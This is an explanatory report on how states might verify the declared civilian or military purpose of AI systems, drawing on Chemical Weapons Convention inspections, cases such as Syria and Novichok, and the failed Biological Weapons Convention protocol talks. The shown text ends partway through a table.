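# Verifying what rival states say their AI systems are for: lessons from the chemical and biological weapons treaties

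## What verifying a declared purpose means

A fermenter, a steel tank for growing microbes, can be used to make vaccine or to grow bacteria for a bomb. The same chips in a data centre can answer a chatbot's users or pick out targets for an air force. Diplomats call such equipment dual use because it has both civilian and military applications. When a government tells other governments that a fermenter is for vaccine or a data centre is for chatbots, it gives a declared purpose. Verifying that purpose means finding out whether the statement is true, to a standard that a suspicious rival will accept.

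Governments have decades of practice verifying the declared purposes of nuclear material and chemicals, but almost none doing so for AI. Researchers have begun to outline how it might work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests that a state could one day show its rivals that its civilian computers are used for civilian work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists military use among the things a future system might check, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the methods of the UN's nuclear inspectors for ones that AI governance could borrow.

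### Capability, activity, purpose and intent

Capability is what a state's equipment, materials and people would let it do. Activity is what they are doing at a given moment. Purpose is the use that the activity serves, and intent is what the government means to do, now or later. In public debate, people often confuse these, usually by treating capability as proof of intent. The arms control specialist Ifft gives the standard example in *Witness for the Prosecution*: every country with a developed drug industry has the capability to make biological weapons, though this sounds dire when said of a single country.

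Iran in the autumn of 2025 illustrates the difference between capability, activity and intent. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, said the country had roughly 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. He also said there was no sign that Iran was seeking a bomb (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran uranium enough for ten bombs*, 2025). The IAEA could estimate Iran's capability, but that estimate did not establish its intent. A week later, Grossi said in an interview that Iran did not seem to be enriching uranium but that the agency had detected renewed movement at the nuclear sites, which his inspectors could not fully enter (PBS News, *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*, 2025). Observing such activity may not reveal its purpose, because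 lorries near a bombed stockpile might be carrying uranium away or clearing rubble, and a satellite photograph may well fit both explanations.

An inspector can observe capability fairly directly by measuring tanks, weighing uranium or counting chips, but only at sites the inspector knows about. The inspector can also observe activity if a person or an instrument is there at the time, or if honest records survive. Purpose, however, has to be inferred. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that a spacecraft docking with a satellite to repair it makes the same approach as one docking to sabotage it. The inspector has to judge by who pays for the work, where the product goes, and whether the scale makes sense for the stated use.

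Intent is even harder to verify, partly because a government may not have made up its mind. Ifft treats it as a problem beyond gathering and interpreting data, and some treaties avoid it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for one, a choice its negotiators made deliberately after discussing the point. Banning an observable event avoids arguments about motives, which isn't possible when the promise is about what something is for.

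### Two treaties that ban by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1993. Both restrict microbes or chemicals according to their purpose rather than banning them outright. The BWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents and toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or weapons to deliver them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). Under the CWC, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical attack, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

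Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Unlike a list, it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The rule depends on what a chemical is intended for, which an inspector cannot see, but it also requires the quantity to fit the stated purpose, and an inspector can measure that. A laboratory that says it keeps nerve agent to test gas masks could justify a few grams but not ten tonnes.

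Only the CWC has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty set up. A BWC member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Talks on giving the BWC its own inspectorate collapsed in 2001.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring gathers data, such as satellite pictures, meter readings and an inspector's notes. Verification, in Ifft's usage, is a judgement "made at the political level" about whether a party is keeping its promise. Enforcement is whatever other states then do about it. Usage is loose, and *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats monitoring as part of verification. The distinction still matters because different people do each job, and one can succeed while the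 next fails. In the treaties between Washington and Moscow, inspection teams could report an "ambiguity", but only governments could call it a "violation". In 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council and the General Assembly for breaking its nuclear safeguards obligations. The monitoring and the judgement had both worked, but neither the Council nor the Assembly had acted by the time Ifft wrote.

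In *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) also found that, across three US–Russian treaties, whether the parties settled a compliance concern often depended more on politics than on technique. Better instruments improve monitoring, but they do little for a government that would rather not know about a violation or has no good response to one.

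Monitoring also does not have to catch every violation. As UNIDIR observes, a would-be violator can never be sure of going unnoticed, and that uncertainty is itself a deterrent. When George Shultz, the US secretary of state, defended a missile treaty in 1988, he told senators that there was no such thing as 100 percent verification and that this treaty had enough. Verification is usually called "adequate" when it leaves no more doubt than a government decides it can accept. That level depends on the stakes, so checks need to be much tighter when a missed violation could lead to a war than when it could lead to a trade dispute.

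Writers on AI borrow two terms from computer security for the sides of a check. The prover makes a claim and the verifier tests it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, allow the prover to be a company or a government, and the verifier to be a government or a third party. When rival states check each other, each is both prover and verifier. These writers don't assume that the prover is honest. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider a state that follows the rules only to the extent that it expects to get caught breaking them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes opponents with billions of dollars to spend on AI and potentially billions more to spend on defeating the checks.

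The prover usually begins with a declaration, a formal report of the sites, materials or activities that the agreement covers. Baker and colleagues divide what follows into two tasks, checking that the declared activity follows the rules and checking that there is no undeclared activity. The second is much harder. A state can prove that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues note, but no demonstration can prove that it lacks one. Accounting for chip use helps. If a country has a known number of chips and can account for 95 percent of their running time on permitted work, at most 5 percent is left for anything else, unless there are chips the verifier doesn't know about.

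### Distinguishability and integration

The technology affects how much checking a promise needs and how much a state can tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe split the vague label "dual use" into two properties that explain much of the variation.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has heavy armour and very large guns, which a cargo ship lacks. The naval powers could therefore limit battleships in the treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspectors, relying on their own intelligence services to watch the shipyards.

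Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection may reveal. Ships are highly integrated, which makes inspecting them a problem. An inspector who enters a shipyard to measure one battleship passes every other naval and commercial vessel in the yard and learns things that have nothing to do with the treaty.

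When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need more intrusive inspection to detect violations, but when the technology is also present everywhere, they resist inspection because it discloses secrets. Both problems arose when the United States and the Soviet Union tried, from 1978, to ban weapons that destroy satellites. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the banned list. The Americans replied that the Shuttle would have no such role, but struggled to devise any way for the Soviets to verify this declared purpose. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections would not solve the problem because the information they disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk" to American military and civilian space systems. Further talks later in the decade also failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of poor distinguishability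 and high integration the "dead zone" for arms control.

According to Harack and colleagues, however, the severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it is irrelevant to the agreement, and what the other side's spies already know. A check that gave the verifier only a yes or no would do the prover very little harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes this ideal as one party learning that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets.

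### The parts of an AI system

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text, images or other material the model learns from, and algorithms are the code that turns the data into a model. Compute is the processing capacity needed to run that code. It is supplied by specialised chips and measured in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Data and code can be copied in seconds without leaving a trace. Chips are physical objects, and developing the largest models takes thousands of them running for months in data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. Most proposals for verifying AI therefore start from the hardware.

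Training produces the model. Chips process the data repeatedly and adjust a very long list of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are saved as a file. During inference, chips use these weights to compute an answer to a user's question. Developers can also train a finished model a little further to specialise it, which takes far less compute than the original training.

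Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop them separately, whether they deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart by nearly all of these criteria. The same data-centre racks can serve a hospital or a general staff, a general-purpose model is useful to both, and conversion may take no more than loading another file or typing a different request. Integration is also high and rising. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect international controls on military AI to fail because of the conflict between detection and disclosure. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that nobody could then respond until the damage is done.

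Most of what a model does comes from its weights, not from the source code, where they expect the signs of military use to be hidden. This makes detection look even harder, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. Even if a state opened its code to inspectors and gave away valuable secrets, the inspectors might still not learn what the model was for.

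The forecast is weaker on disclosure, because it assumes that inspectors will see and remember whatever is in the room. Software can examine secret data and report only the agreed answer, and both sides can read its code beforehand. Largely for this reason, Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after a few years of serious work. They exclude weapons and other mobile devices, which they expect to remain very difficult to check in detail.

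Several tools for this recur throughout the subject. An attestation is a signed technical statement about what hardware or software is running. In a common version, a chip computes a fingerprint of the program that has just loaded and signs it with a secret key that the chip's maker installed; anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A commitment is a similar fingerprint of a record, such as a training log, which the prover hands over in advance. It reveals nothing about the record, but it lets the verifier detect whether the prover later substitutes a different one. Re-execution means rerunning a sample of the claimed computation to see whether it gives the recorded result. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, shields code and data from outsiders while the chip works on them and can produce an attestation of what ran. Companies built it for commercial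 customers, and Harack thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on today's versions against a determined effort by the United States or China.

Even a perfect attestation describes an activity, not its purpose. Baker and colleagues warn of the large leap from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. Determining what that use is for requires a second leap. A signed statement may establish that a certain model, on certain chips, turned a batch of satellite photographs into a list of buildings with their coordinates. A relief agency responding to an earthquake would want that list, and so would an artillery unit. The computation can be identical in both cases, with only the recipient of the list being different.

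## How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks chemical plants

Since 1997, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have had to check the purpose of chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. For example, ink makers and textile printers use thiodiglycol, a liquid that armies have also used to make mustard gas. Inspectors can't tell from the liquid itself which use is intended. The CWC combines a very broad ban with a much narrower system of declarations and inspections, and most of the treaty's problems have involved activities that the ban covers but the system doesn't check.

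### A broad ban and three lists

Article II of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of how or where it is made. The general purpose criterion applies to these chemicals and to their precursors, the ingredients that react to form them. It therefore covers the chlorine at waterworks, and no inspectorate could visit every waterworks. For this reason, the treaty has three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that states must account for. Using an unlisted chemical as a weapon is just as illegal, but states generally do not have to report how much of it they have.

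OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, sets out the criteria for the treaty's three schedules of chemicals. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 holds chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

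A state may keep no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. The main facility where it makes them may not have a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres, a limit an inspector can check by measuring the vessels. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that reported plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026, including the United States, China, India and Iran.

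The Verification Annex, the technical part of the treaty, sets thresholds for ordinary commercial plants by annual tonnage. The Schedule 2 threshold covers what a plant makes, processes or consumes, while the thresholds for the other two categories cover only what it makes.

| Category | A state declares a site above | Inspectors may visit above | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
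| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The plants in the last row make nothing on any list, but negotiators included them because of what their equipment could make. In guidance for plant managers, the UK government (2016) explains that such sites are relevant because of their versatile production capabilities. A pesticide or drug factory with general-purpose reactors can change products from one month to the next. Many chemical weapons contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, so the threshold is lower for chemicals with those elements. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, such as oil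 refineries, are exempt.

Every member must set up a National Authority, an office that collects the figures from companies and sends them to the OPCW in The Hague. The British authority writes to about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Declarations on the past year are due by the end of March, and forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 plants are due at least 60 days before the new year begins. The OPCW found that 69 of the 90 states that had declarable activities in 2024 and eventually reported them met the deadline. Kuwait's declaration arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

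Late forms are usually a sign of an understaffed office. The more serious weakness is that some governments have no legal power to make companies give them information. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that 62 member states had no implementing law or only a partial one. If a government doesn't know about a plant, the plant won't be on the list from which inspectors choose.

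### One plant, from selection to report

Suppose a company blends about 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year into ink. Because this is over the one-tonne reporting threshold, the company reports the plant's location, what it does with the chemical, how much it handled last year and how much it expects to handle next year. A plant that handles more than ten tonnes of this class of chemical can also expect a first inspection within a year of its initial declaration, according to the *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from India's National Authority.

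After that first visit, the OPCW decides how often to return to a Schedule 2 plant based on the risk posed by the chemical, the plant and its activities. For the much larger number of Schedule 3 and unscheduled-chemical plants, a computer selects sites at random, weighted for geography and for what the OPCW knows about each site. The treaty caps each country's yearly visits across these two categories at three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 60 such sites would get at most six visits and one with 1,000 would get at most 20, so the countries with the largest chemical industries have the smallest share of their sites inspected.

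The OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches the ink plant. Governments see the list of inspectors and can object to individuals on it, but only before the OPCW announces a visit. The team lands at an agreed airport, where officials may check its instruments against a list of approved equipment. It then travels to the plant with an escort. The managers have up to three hours to explain the layout, the safety rules and the work, and the team gives them its inspection plan.

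The inspectors check that the declared quantities are right, that nobody is diverting the thiodiglycol, and that the plant is not making anything on Schedule 1. They start by walking the route the chemical takes from the delivery bay to the finished ink. They look for equipment the stated product would not need, such as far more protection against poisoning than making ink requires. They can interview staff with government representatives present, and they can ask for photographs, which the host takes.

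Inspectors next check the plant's records, using ordinary bookkeeping. Suppose the plant began the year with 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol, received another 41 and ended the year with 2. Then 42 tonnes should have gone into ink. If the batch records show 42 tonnes going into the mixing tanks and the sales ledger shows about the right volume of ink leaving, the account balances. If the batch records show only 37, the managers have to explain the other five tonnes. They may well produce a spill report or a spoiled batch, which an inspector can also check. Hiding a real shortfall would take more than one forged figure, because the suppliers' invoices, tank readings, batch sheets, customers' orders and waste records would all have to agree.

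Sampling can catch a plant that has forged its records well enough to pass the other checks. At the inspectors' request, plant staff draw a sample while the inspectors watch. The host keeps a portion, and the inspectors analyse theirs on site if possible. To protect trade secrets, they can run the instrument in a restricted mode, in which the software compares the sample only with the OPCW's library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports whether there is a match, without revealing what else the sample contains. If doubts remain, the sample may go to laboratories abroad that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. Sampling is rare, and the great majority of inspections rely on touring the plant and checking its records. For 2025, the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections but only six missions with sampling and analysis, or 3 percent.

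The ink company is likely to worry more about protecting its recipe than about the thiodiglycol. It can show the inspectors the line in the batch sheet that concerns them and cover the others. If they want to enter a part of the site that the declaration does not mention, they have to negotiate, and the host may instead offer a look through a doorway or a different document with the information they need. This practice, called managed access, works because the inspectors only need to know where 42 tonnes of one liquid went, and most of the company's secrets have no bearing on that.

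Before leaving, the team reviews its preliminary findings with the hosts and tries to clear up anything ambiguous. It then has ten days to write a factual report. The government can add comments, and the director-general must receive the report and any comments within 30 days of the inspection. If something remains unexplained, the director-general asks the government for clarification, and takes the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council if the answer does not settle it. The Council has 41 member states and oversees the organisation between its annual conferences.

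If the quantities agree, the equipment suits ink and no banned chemical turns up, the inspectors can reasonably infer that the plant was used as declared that year. They learn nothing about any workshop elsewhere that the company never declared.

### Challenge inspection

Article IX was meant for the second workshop. Any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. It sends the request, with the location and its grounds for suspicion, to the director-general and the Executive Council at the same time. The accused government has no right to refuse. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it. Diplomats call this a red-light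 procedure because the inspection proceeds unless the Council blocks it.

The inspectors may then land with as little as 12 hours' notice. The host may dispute the perimeter around the area that the accuser wants inspected and propose a different one. It must bring the team to a perimeter within 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country and let it inside within 108 hours of arrival. Counting the 12 hours' notice, a determined government has five days before it must let the inspectors in. During that time, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles on their way out, which makes it hard to remove a production line. A team of chemists with a small laboratory could clean up a lot in five days, although traces of some agents last for years.

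Managed access lets the host hide more here than at the ink plant, because the site may be a missile factory or an intelligence headquarters. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random from a large number, so that it exposes only some rooms but can't know in advance which ones. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show the inspectors in some other way that what it is hiding is unrelated to the accusation.

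In October 2025, more than 28 years after the treaty took effect, the OPCW reported that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection. States may have held back for several reasons. Sending inspectors to the wrong building, or to the right one a week late, could help the accused state claim innocence. A precise accusation may expose the spy or satellite that supplied the evidence. The accused state can also retaliate with a request of its own. The procedure may have deterred some violations, but there is no way to count them, and the OPCW has practised it only in exercises with cooperative hosts.

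The United States wrote exceptions to the treaty into its own law. The 1998 act that put the treaty into effect there allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, a right that the CWC doesn't contain. It also forbids anyone to take samples from an American site to a laboratory abroad. That ban could matter a great deal in a serious dispute, since few rivals would accept a test result that came only from laboratories in the accused state. The president's right of refusal has had no practical effect on challenge inspections so far, because there have been none, but any government that wants to turn inspectors away can now cite it as a precedent.

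### How the procedure came about

The United States had originally asked for much tougher checks. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980, and in April 1984 George Bush, then vice-president, brought them a draft treaty with what became known as "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union had long regarded inspectors as legalized spies and rejected the idea. In August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that his government would accept short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. Two months later, Soviet officers showed foreign diplomats their chemical munitions at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga.

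Once the Soviet Union agreed, Western governments had to consider what it would be like to have Soviet inspectors in their own laboratories. Britain staged practice challenge inspections at some of its most sensitive military sites to find out how much a visitor would learn and how much the hosts could hide. In 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a more limited procedure, which led to managed access and the long timetable. The final text is therefore weaker than what both superpowers had at some point said they would accept.

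Trial inspections helped shape the routine system. From 1988, a number of governments ran them at working plants with help from the chemical industry, and reported back to Geneva on how long a visit took, which records were useful and what companies minded showing. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles, also tested declarations with each other. In September 1989, their foreign ministers signed an agreement in Wyoming to exchange data on their stockpiles and visit each other's sites. The Soviet Union put its own stock at about 40,000 tonnes. Each side could then compare the other's figures with its own intelligence estimates, years before there were any international inspectors.

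The conference finished the text in September 1992. States began signing it in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997, five days after the US Senate approved it. Russia ratified it that November.

### What the inspectorate has done

The OPCW's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. According to the OPCW, its members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all of it. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Fourteen states also declared 97 former production plants, and they have destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. Inspectors and instruments monitored the plants where weapons were destroyed while those plants were operating, which was far more intensive than verification at any commercial site.

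Inspections of industry are sparser. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 of them in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025. States have declared very roughly 5,000 industrial sites, most of them in the unscheduled category, and the OPCW has roughly a hundred inspectors. At 200 inspections a year, it makes one visit for every 25 sites, though Schedule 2 plants get more than their share. The number of inspections fell during the pandemic and has been slow to recover. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241, the old annual figure, for 2027. India (2025) complained about the delay, saying that 241 would restore the old level, not increase it.

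Money is part of the reason. Members' assessed contributions for 2026 come to just over 80 million euros, according to a draft decision by the OPCW (2025). Arias told members in November 2025 that most of them paid late. The organisation had used up its cash reserve that October, and even a full reserve lasts only about five weeks.

The OPCW keeps inspection reports confidential, and it has never announced that a routine visit uncovered a weapons programme at a declared commercial plant. This could mean that inspections deter diversion, or equally that a government with a weapons programme would not put it at a site it had already declared. The known cases fit the second explanation. Members of the treaty committed the worst violations. The treaty had 193 members at the end of 2025, according to *Chemical weapons and security threats* by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute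 (SIPRI). Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation shipped out during a civil war. By January 2016 the OPCW had checked the stockpile against Syria's list and verified that every declared item was gone, which was a remarkable achievement.

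Syria's declaration was itself false. From 2014 a special OPCW group, the Declaration Assessment Team, compared it with samples, documents and interviews and repeatedly found discrepancies. The team opened 26 issues over the next decade and closed only seven. Other special missions investigated the chemical attacks and found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after joining the treaty. Chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules, so Syria did not have to declare how much it held, but dropping it on a town is plainly chemical warfare. In 2018 members voted to let the OPCW name the perpetrators of such attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation. The team that names perpetrators could not enter the country until February 2025.

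By then Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, in December 2024, and the new one had promised to cooperate. The OPCW's teams visited 19 sites in the following months, 15 of which Syria had never declared. Arias told members that the old government had deliberately left many important elements of its programme out of its declaration. The OPCW (2026) reported that by March 2026 its teams had been to 20 locations and taken 19 samples, and that the Syrian authorities had handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. At least two of the locations appeared to be sites that Syria should have declared.

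The search then stalled. A briefing to the UN Security Council on 10 March reported that further visits were on hold because of the conflict in the region (transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). In May the OPCW confirmed the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (JNS, *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference in late November that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The work depends heavily on voluntary donations, and in October Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

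Inspectors correctly reported for years that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, but they did not learn where the bombs were until after a revolution. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government declared its stockpile in 2004, and after his fall in 2011 the new authorities reported mustard-filled shells that he had kept back.

### Novichok

A state can even more easily leave a weapon out of its declaration if the weapon is not on the convention's schedules. Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, in the last decades of the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, revealed them to the press in 1992 and was jailed for it. The agents were not on the schedules, and Russia did not declare them. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile, which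 did not include them.

Less than six months later, in the English city of Salisbury, a Novichok agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain asked the OPCW for technical assistance, and laboratories chosen by the organisation confirmed what the chemical was. The case against Russia came from British police and intelligence work, and Russia denies responsibility.

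The members responded by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. That August, Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia. The OPCW's laboratories later found in his samples a nerve agent structurally similar to the newly listed ones but not itself listed. He recovered, but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, Britain, France, Sweden and two other European states accused Russia of murdering him with a different chemical weapon, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page by the Washington think tank FDD.

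Routine inspection had almost no chance of finding any of this. An assassin needs only a tiny quantity, and a military laboratory can make it without using a commercial plant. A challenge inspection might in theory have reached such a laboratory, but nobody requested one. The weapon was illegal despite the gap in the lists, because the general purpose criterion already covered it.

### Ukraine and Sudan

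The war in Ukraine raises a different difficulty because the chemical most often involved is tear gas, which police forces keep openly. The CWC allows it for law enforcement but forbids it as a method of warfare. Governments must declare which riot control agents they hold, but not how much, and they do not have to accept routine inspections of them. Arias concluded that his staff cannot verify whether states use these chemicals only for law enforcement.

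Ukraine asked the OPCW to identify chemicals from the front. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, two laboratories working independently each confirmed the tear gas CS in grenades and soil. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and the OPCW's experts concluded that nobody had tampered with them in transit. The experts did not say who had used the gas, because Ukraine had not asked them to investigate that. In July 2025, Dutch and German intelligence services accused Russia of using both tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Italy (2025) repeated the chloropicrin accusation at the OPCW that November. Chloropicrin is a Schedule 3 chemical that farmers use to fumigate soil, so an inspector could find no violations at a factory that makes it and still not learn what soldiers did with a few canisters of the product.

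Russia has made its own allegations, and in July 2025 it asked the OPCW for help over what it described as Ukrainian plans to use chemical weapons. Four months later, Russia and the OPCW were still negotiating the terms of a visit, including legal protection for the experts.

The procedure has barely begun in Sudan's case. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked the Sudanese government to explain reports of chemical attacks in its civil war, and the parties have been exchanging letters while the Council monitors the exchange. The OPCW's staff can follow the news, but they cannot open a case. Arias reminded members that his office "has no authority to seize itself of any matter", so an investigation cannot start until a government requests one.

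## What the biological weapons protocol proposed and how the talks failed

The BWC has no inspectors, so its members have to monitor each other. They can take a suspicion to the UN Security Council, but Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France can each veto an investigation there. Over the years, members added two voluntary measures, an annual exchange of forms about their laboratories and vaccine plants, and formal meetings at which a state could air an accusation. Cuba used such a meeting in 1997 to pursue allegations against the United States.

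In the early 1990s, revelations about secret Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes persuaded many governments that the Biological Weapons Convention needed stronger checks. They spent the next decade trying to add a protocol, a supplementary treaty with declarations, visits and an inspectorate. The talks collapsed in the summer of 2001, and the role of the United States in the collapse is still disputed.

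### From an expert study to a mandate

Several governments wanted to start negotiating in 1991. Ward (2004) recalls in *The BWC Protocol* that the United States blocked them because it thought no international body could verify the ban. As a compromise, members set up VEREX, a group of scientific experts, to study whether verification was technically feasible.

VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible verification measures. Governments could carry out some from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, tracking equipment sales or studying satellite photographs. Others required visiting a site to question staff, audit records or take samples. The experts concluded that no single measure would show whether a state was complying but that some combinations could be useful. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", but the study kept verification under discussion until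 American policy changed.

The US position changed with Bill Clinton's election. His officials still doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the BWC in the strict sense, but thought more openness about biological work might deter violations. In September 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding agreement.

The group's mandate had four parts, largely because governments wanted different things. Western states wanted measures to promote compliance. The mandate also covered improvements to the voluntary exchanges. Russia would not support negotiations unless they also dealt with "definitions of terms and objective criteria". The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, insisted on measures to carry out Article X, in which members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment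 and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The group worked by consensus, so any government could hold up the whole agreement until it got the part it wanted.

The negotiations began in 1995 and regularly drew more than 50 states. From 1997 the delegates worked on a "rolling text", with square brackets around any disputed wording. By the spring of 2001 it had grown to 343 pages. The chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had spent months consulting delegations in private, and on 30 March 2001 he issued his own draft of about 210 pages. This "composite text" proposed a compromise on every open issue.

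### What the composite text would have required

According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, Tóth's draft would have created an organisation of about 250 people in The Hague or Geneva. The organisation would have collected declarations, visited sites and investigated accusations.

Each state would first have declared any biological weapons it had held since 1946 and any defence programme from the previous ten years, and then submitted a list of sites every April. The list would have included all laboratories with the highest level of containment, built for the most dangerous germs. It would have included laboratories one level down only if they were above a certain size and did certain kinds of work, such as making vaccines. States would also have declared sites working with listed germs and toxins, and some production plants. They would have summarised all their biodefence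 work but listed only the larger defence facilities, giving the amounts of agent held there in broad ranges, such as 10 to 50 grams.

The organisation could have made no more than 120 visits a year worldwide. Between half and three-quarters of them would have been "randomly selected transparency visits" to declared sites. A state with more declared sites would have been more likely to get one, with a maximum of seven a year. The host would have had 14 days' notice of a team of at most four people, and would have operated the cameras and decided how much the visitors saw. By contrast, a chemical plant that handles mustard gas ingredients gets as little as 48 hours' notice, and inspectors can ask for samples. The draft protocol also made a further concession to industry. Brugger reported in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed* that many large makers of drugs and antibiotics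 would have been exempt from random visits at least until the protocol's first review conference, due within five years of its entry into force.

Other visits would have cleared up doubts about a declaration. Suppose a government noticed that its neighbour had left a large vaccine plant off its declaration. It would have written to the neighbour and then asked for a meeting. If that didn't settle the matter, the head of the organisation could have suggested a visit. The neighbour would have had 21 days to offer one. After that, the organisation's Executive Council could have voted to impose a visit, with seven days' notice. At least four weeks would have passed between the suggestion and an imposed visit. The remaining visits would have gone to states that wanted technical help.

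A state with a serious accusation could have requested an investigation, either of a particular facility or "in the field", where someone had apparently used a weapon or an unusual disease had broken out. The 51-member Council would have voted on whether the investigation went ahead, under rules that varied with the accusation.

| What the accuser wants investigated | When the investigation goes ahead |
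|---|---|
| A suspect facility | Only if a majority votes for it |
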